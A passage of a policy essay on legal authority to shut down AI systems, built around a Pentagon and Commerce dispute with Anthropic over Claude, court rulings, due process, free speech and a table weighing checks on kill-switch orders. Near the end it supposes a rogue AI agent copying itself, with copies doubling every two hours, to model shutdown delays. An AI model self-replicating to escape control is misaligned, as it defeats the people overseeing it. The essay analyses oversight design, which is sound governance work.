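A threat can achieve what an order would, without leaving anything for a court to review. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that the company was both a danger to the country and indispensable to it, so at least one was probably made more to apply pressure than to protect security.

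Anthropic refused, and the threat became public. If it had agreed, the threat might have stayed private, so threats probably work more often than the known cases suggest. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the label. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* quotes a critic who thinks anyone who does business with the government will now be under the threat.

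Officials can also bargain over ending an order. Anthropic's promises before the June restrictions ended included faster reports of jailbreaks, which directly addressed the danger officials had cited. Anthropic also promised to supply computing power for government tests, which went beyond that danger. A company whose best product is offline is in a weak position to object to such additional terms.

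### Stretching the power

The 2018 procurement law shows how a security power can be used far beyond its original purpose. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the court turned a law meant to guard against foreign espionage into a way to coerce American suppliers. CCIA, a technology trade group, filed a brief on Anthropic's side, but the change it describes is real. The law's text refers to sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions, yet the majority applied it to a company that had stated its restrictions openly in a contract.

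Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that in June the Commerce Secretary similarly applied export law to the mere use of a model. The R Street Institute expects the precedent to outlast the dispute, because any later administration could use the same kind of order against a company it found inconvenient.

The scope of a new shutdown law could grow in the same way. CyberScoop says the House bill gives CISA far too much discretion over what counts as a frontier AI risk. CISA could widen the bill's definitions at each yearly update.

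### Would it be safer to pass no law?

Lisa Klaassen and Frazier warn that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would shut down an AI system and when that would be justified. A dishonest official could exploit either gap. They also cite a poll in which six in ten US adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. People who are that worried may not look closely at a shutdown order that officials say will protect them.

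Rozenshtein, who filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the supply chain case, calls the June order a "standardless export letter" based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts. He thinks Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process. Without standards, judges have little basis for reviewing an order, and companies can't know in advance how to avoid one.

If Congress refused to pass a kill-switch law out of distrust of officials, the statutes that the government used against Anthropic in February and June would remain in place. Congress wrote those statutes for other purposes.

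The Center for Data Innovation opposes rushing into mandatory kill switches, but it still wants Congress to act. Its paper *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) proposes a standard rating system for jailbreaks, so that "severe risk" means the same thing to officials, developers and independent researchers. LawAI argues that governments should aggressively adopt policies that make people safer with little harm to innovation. Setting the rules for a shutdown in advance could be one such policy.

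But a new law doesn't cancel the old ones, so an official who found the new procedure too demanding could go back to export controls. To prevent this, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only way for officials to order a commercial AI system offline, or at least apply the same safeguards to every law they might use instead.

### The developer's own switch

Leaving the switch entirely to developers doesn't remove the danger of abuse. A developer can cut off a critic, a competitor or a customer who won't accept a higher price. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the coding startup Windsurf, Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's direct access to Claude with only a few days' notice. One of Anthropic's founders explained that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. That was a lawful business decision, but it shows how quickly a developer can restrict access to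 a model for reasons unrelated to safety.

The Pentagon feared a more serious version of this. The memo behind the supply chain label warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation if it thought the department had crossed one of the company's red lines. Judge Lin found that Anthropic couldn't do this, because it has no access to models once they run on the department's systems. The D.C. Circuit's majority was less reassured, since Anthropic shapes how each new version behaves.

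The Constitution's limits on punishing speech and denying a hearing bind the government, not private companies. A customer that loses access usually has only its contract to rely on. If Congress requires developers to build better switches, it could also require them to give customers reasons and reasonable notice when they cut off access for anything other than safety. The same law could bar developers from using a safety switch to settle commercial disputes.

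### Free speech

The First Amendment bars officials from punishing a company for its opinions. A company that claims retaliation must show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's action, but the government can still win by proving that it would have acted anyway. This test protects a company well when officials have no other reason to act, but much less well when an official who dislikes the company waits until its model develops a real but minor fault, because the official can then cite the fault as the reason for acting.

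Threatening a shutdown can be unlawful, just as ordering one can. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private businesses into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. An official who hinted at a shutdown unless a developer dropped a campaign group as a customer would probably violate that rule, though the group would have to prove what the official had said.

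American courts haven't settled whether a model's own output counts as protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech. Users have a stronger claim to free-speech protection when an agent publishes or sends what they want to say.

A shutdown order can survive a free-speech challenge if its purpose is unrelated to the message. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned TikTok, which had about 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court accepted that Congress had a legitimate concern about China collecting those users' data. Courts applying the same kind of test would probably uphold an order to stop a model that helps people hack into hospitals, but they would almost certainly reject an order to suspend accounts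 because of their political messages.

### A fair hearing

The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process normally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away something the company has a right to. To decide what procedure is required, courts weigh the company's interest, the risk of a mistake and how far additional procedure would reduce that risk, and the government's interest in acting without that procedure.

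Judge Lin thought notice in February would have made a real difference, because the government's main fear rested on a misunderstanding of what Anthropic could do to a model already in use, which the company could easily have corrected. She found no urgency that excused skipping notice. The D.C. Circuit held that the need to move quickly allowed the department to hear Anthropic afterwards. It also considered any mistake harmless, because Anthropic eventually responded and the Secretary rejected its arguments on 3 June, three months after labeling it.

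Both courts would allow officials to act first in a true emergency. Lin gave the example of freezing a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it. The same reasoning would apply to an agent that might copy itself elsewhere. An order that took effect before a hearing would therefore probably be constitutional if the danger was urgent and a fair hearing followed soon. A suspension that continued for months on the same untested evidence would be much harder to defend.

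Customers would have a weaker claim to a hearing than the company providing the agents. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled that nursing-home residents had no constitutional right to a hearing before the government withdrew the home's certification, even though they might have to move. The Court reasoned that the government had acted against the home and affected the residents only indirectly. A court would probably rule the same way on a hospital that lost its agents, so the hospital would need Congress to give it a right to object.

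The D.C. Circuit's decision matters beyond Anthropic because the House bill would send challenges to shutdown orders to the same court. The majority said judges owe the government more deference on questions of national security. Unless the full court takes a different view, a developer challenging a shutdown order would probably find it hard to win.

### What would each check cost?

The delays in this table are rough estimates for a well-prepared government. They cover only the time a check adds before the first stop.

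| Check | Added delay | Abuse it limits best |
|---|---|---|
| Court approval beforehand | Hours to days | Silencing people; orders with no legal basis |
| Court review soon afterwards | None | Punishing a company |
| Independent agency | Minutes to hours | Punishing a company; helping its rivals |
| Written findings | Up to an hour | Orders based on a grudge |
| Automatic expiry | None | Using a temporary order as a permanent ban |
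| Publication | None, if it follows the stop | Helping rivals; silencing people |
| Compensation | None | Careless orders |
| Equal treatment | None, if the tests follow the stop | Helping rivals |

Requiring a court to approve a shutdown order beforehand keeps officials from acting alone. But a judge who hears only the government's side, late at night, may know little more about the model than the official does. Such a judge can more easily reject an order that has no legal basis than one based on a technical mistake.

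Review afterwards lets the company respond, but only a deadline ensures that it happens quickly. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the supply chain label on 11 March. The court refused four weeks later, calling the stakes for Anthropic "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Although the court had expedited the case, it didn't rule on it until late September, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Lin blocked the parallel actions 17 days after Anthropic sued, but a startup might not survive even that wait.

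An independent agency would leave the decision to use a kill switch to officials who serve fixed terms and whom the president can't easily fire. This would add very little delay if a duty officer could issue the first order and the agency's leaders voted on it the next morning. But the protection may not last, because the Supreme Court has in recent years weakened Congress's power to shield such officials from dismissal.

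Before acting, an official could write short findings on what happened, which system was responsible, what evidence supports that, and why a milder measure wouldn't work. This would make it harder to invent a reason later, as the government may have done with its four-page memo. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* also calls for a written reason, along with a stated threshold, a way to contest the decision and an independent check.

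Automatic expiry makes officials justify an order again after a few days, but it only works if renewal takes some effort. Under US law a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year for more than four decades. Requiring a judge to approve each renewal would keep renewal from becoming routine.

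The government could publish the rules in advance, announce each order within a day or two, and withhold the technical details of a flaw until the developer has fixed it, so publication doesn't have to help attackers. Procedure 303 keeps even the rules secret, so the people it might cut off can't tell whether the phone companies and state officials who can follow it have done so.

Compensation would make officials consider the losses from a needless stop. In the earlier illustrative example, the regulator that feared blame would order a stop whenever the chance of disaster passed 0.2%. If compensation made it count half of society's losses from stopping instead of a tenth, that threshold would rise to 1%, closer to the ideal of 2%. A small agency that had to pay all the compensation from its own budget might become too afraid to act, so a separate public fund would be safer. Congress could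 also limit compensation to stops that officials ordered without a reasonable basis, since honest false alarms are normal in emergencies.

Equal treatment requires officials to test comparable systems for the same fault. Testing them all before ordering any shutdown could take days, but officials could stop one model immediately and test its rivals within a week. If the rivals had the same fault, officials would have to restrict them too, lift the first order or explain why they treated the models differently. Lifting the order may often be best, because a fault that every leading model shares may not justify an emergency stop, and taking all the models offline would leave hospitals and companies with nothing to switch to.

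### Court first or agency first?

Letting an agency act alone differs most from requiring a judge's approval when an emergency unfolds in hours. Suppose a rogue agent has 100 copies and the number doubles every two hours. An agency that can act alone and stops them after one hour would face about 140 copies. If waiting for a judge's approval delayed the shutdown until the seventh hour, there would be about 1,130.

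| Procedure (illustrative figures) | Copies when the stop takes effect | How long an order can last without a judge's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Court first | 1,131 | Not at all |
| Agency first, no deadline | 141 | Until someone sues and wins |
| Agency first, judge must confirm within 48 hours | 141 | 48 hours |

Waiting for the court allows about eight times as many copies. If the copies doubled only every two days, however, there would be 111 after seven hours instead of 101 after one. Involving the judge would then allow only about ten more copies, and officials would have little excuse for not doing so.

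The last row combines a fast start with an early check, as US surveillance law already does. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorize wiretapping of a suspected foreign agent without a court order, but must apply for one within seven days. After the BART episode, California adopted a similar rule for cutting off phone or internet service. State and local officials generally need a court order, but if someone's life is in immediate danger, they can act first and go to a judge promptly afterwards.

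A 48-hour limit would still leave room for abuse. An official could ruin a campaign group's election plans by shutting off its agents for two days, and could issue a second order when the first one lapsed. Congress could require a judge to approve in advance any order aimed at particular users and any repeat order based on the same facts. Neither rule would slow the first response to a spreading population of agents.

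Anthropic's draft bill follows the first row of the table, and the House bill follows the second. Under the House bill, the company has to go to court while its product is offline, find evidence against an order it may barely understand, and persuade judges to suspend that order. A confirmation deadline would shift the burden to the government, which knows why it issued the order and should be able to explain it within two days.
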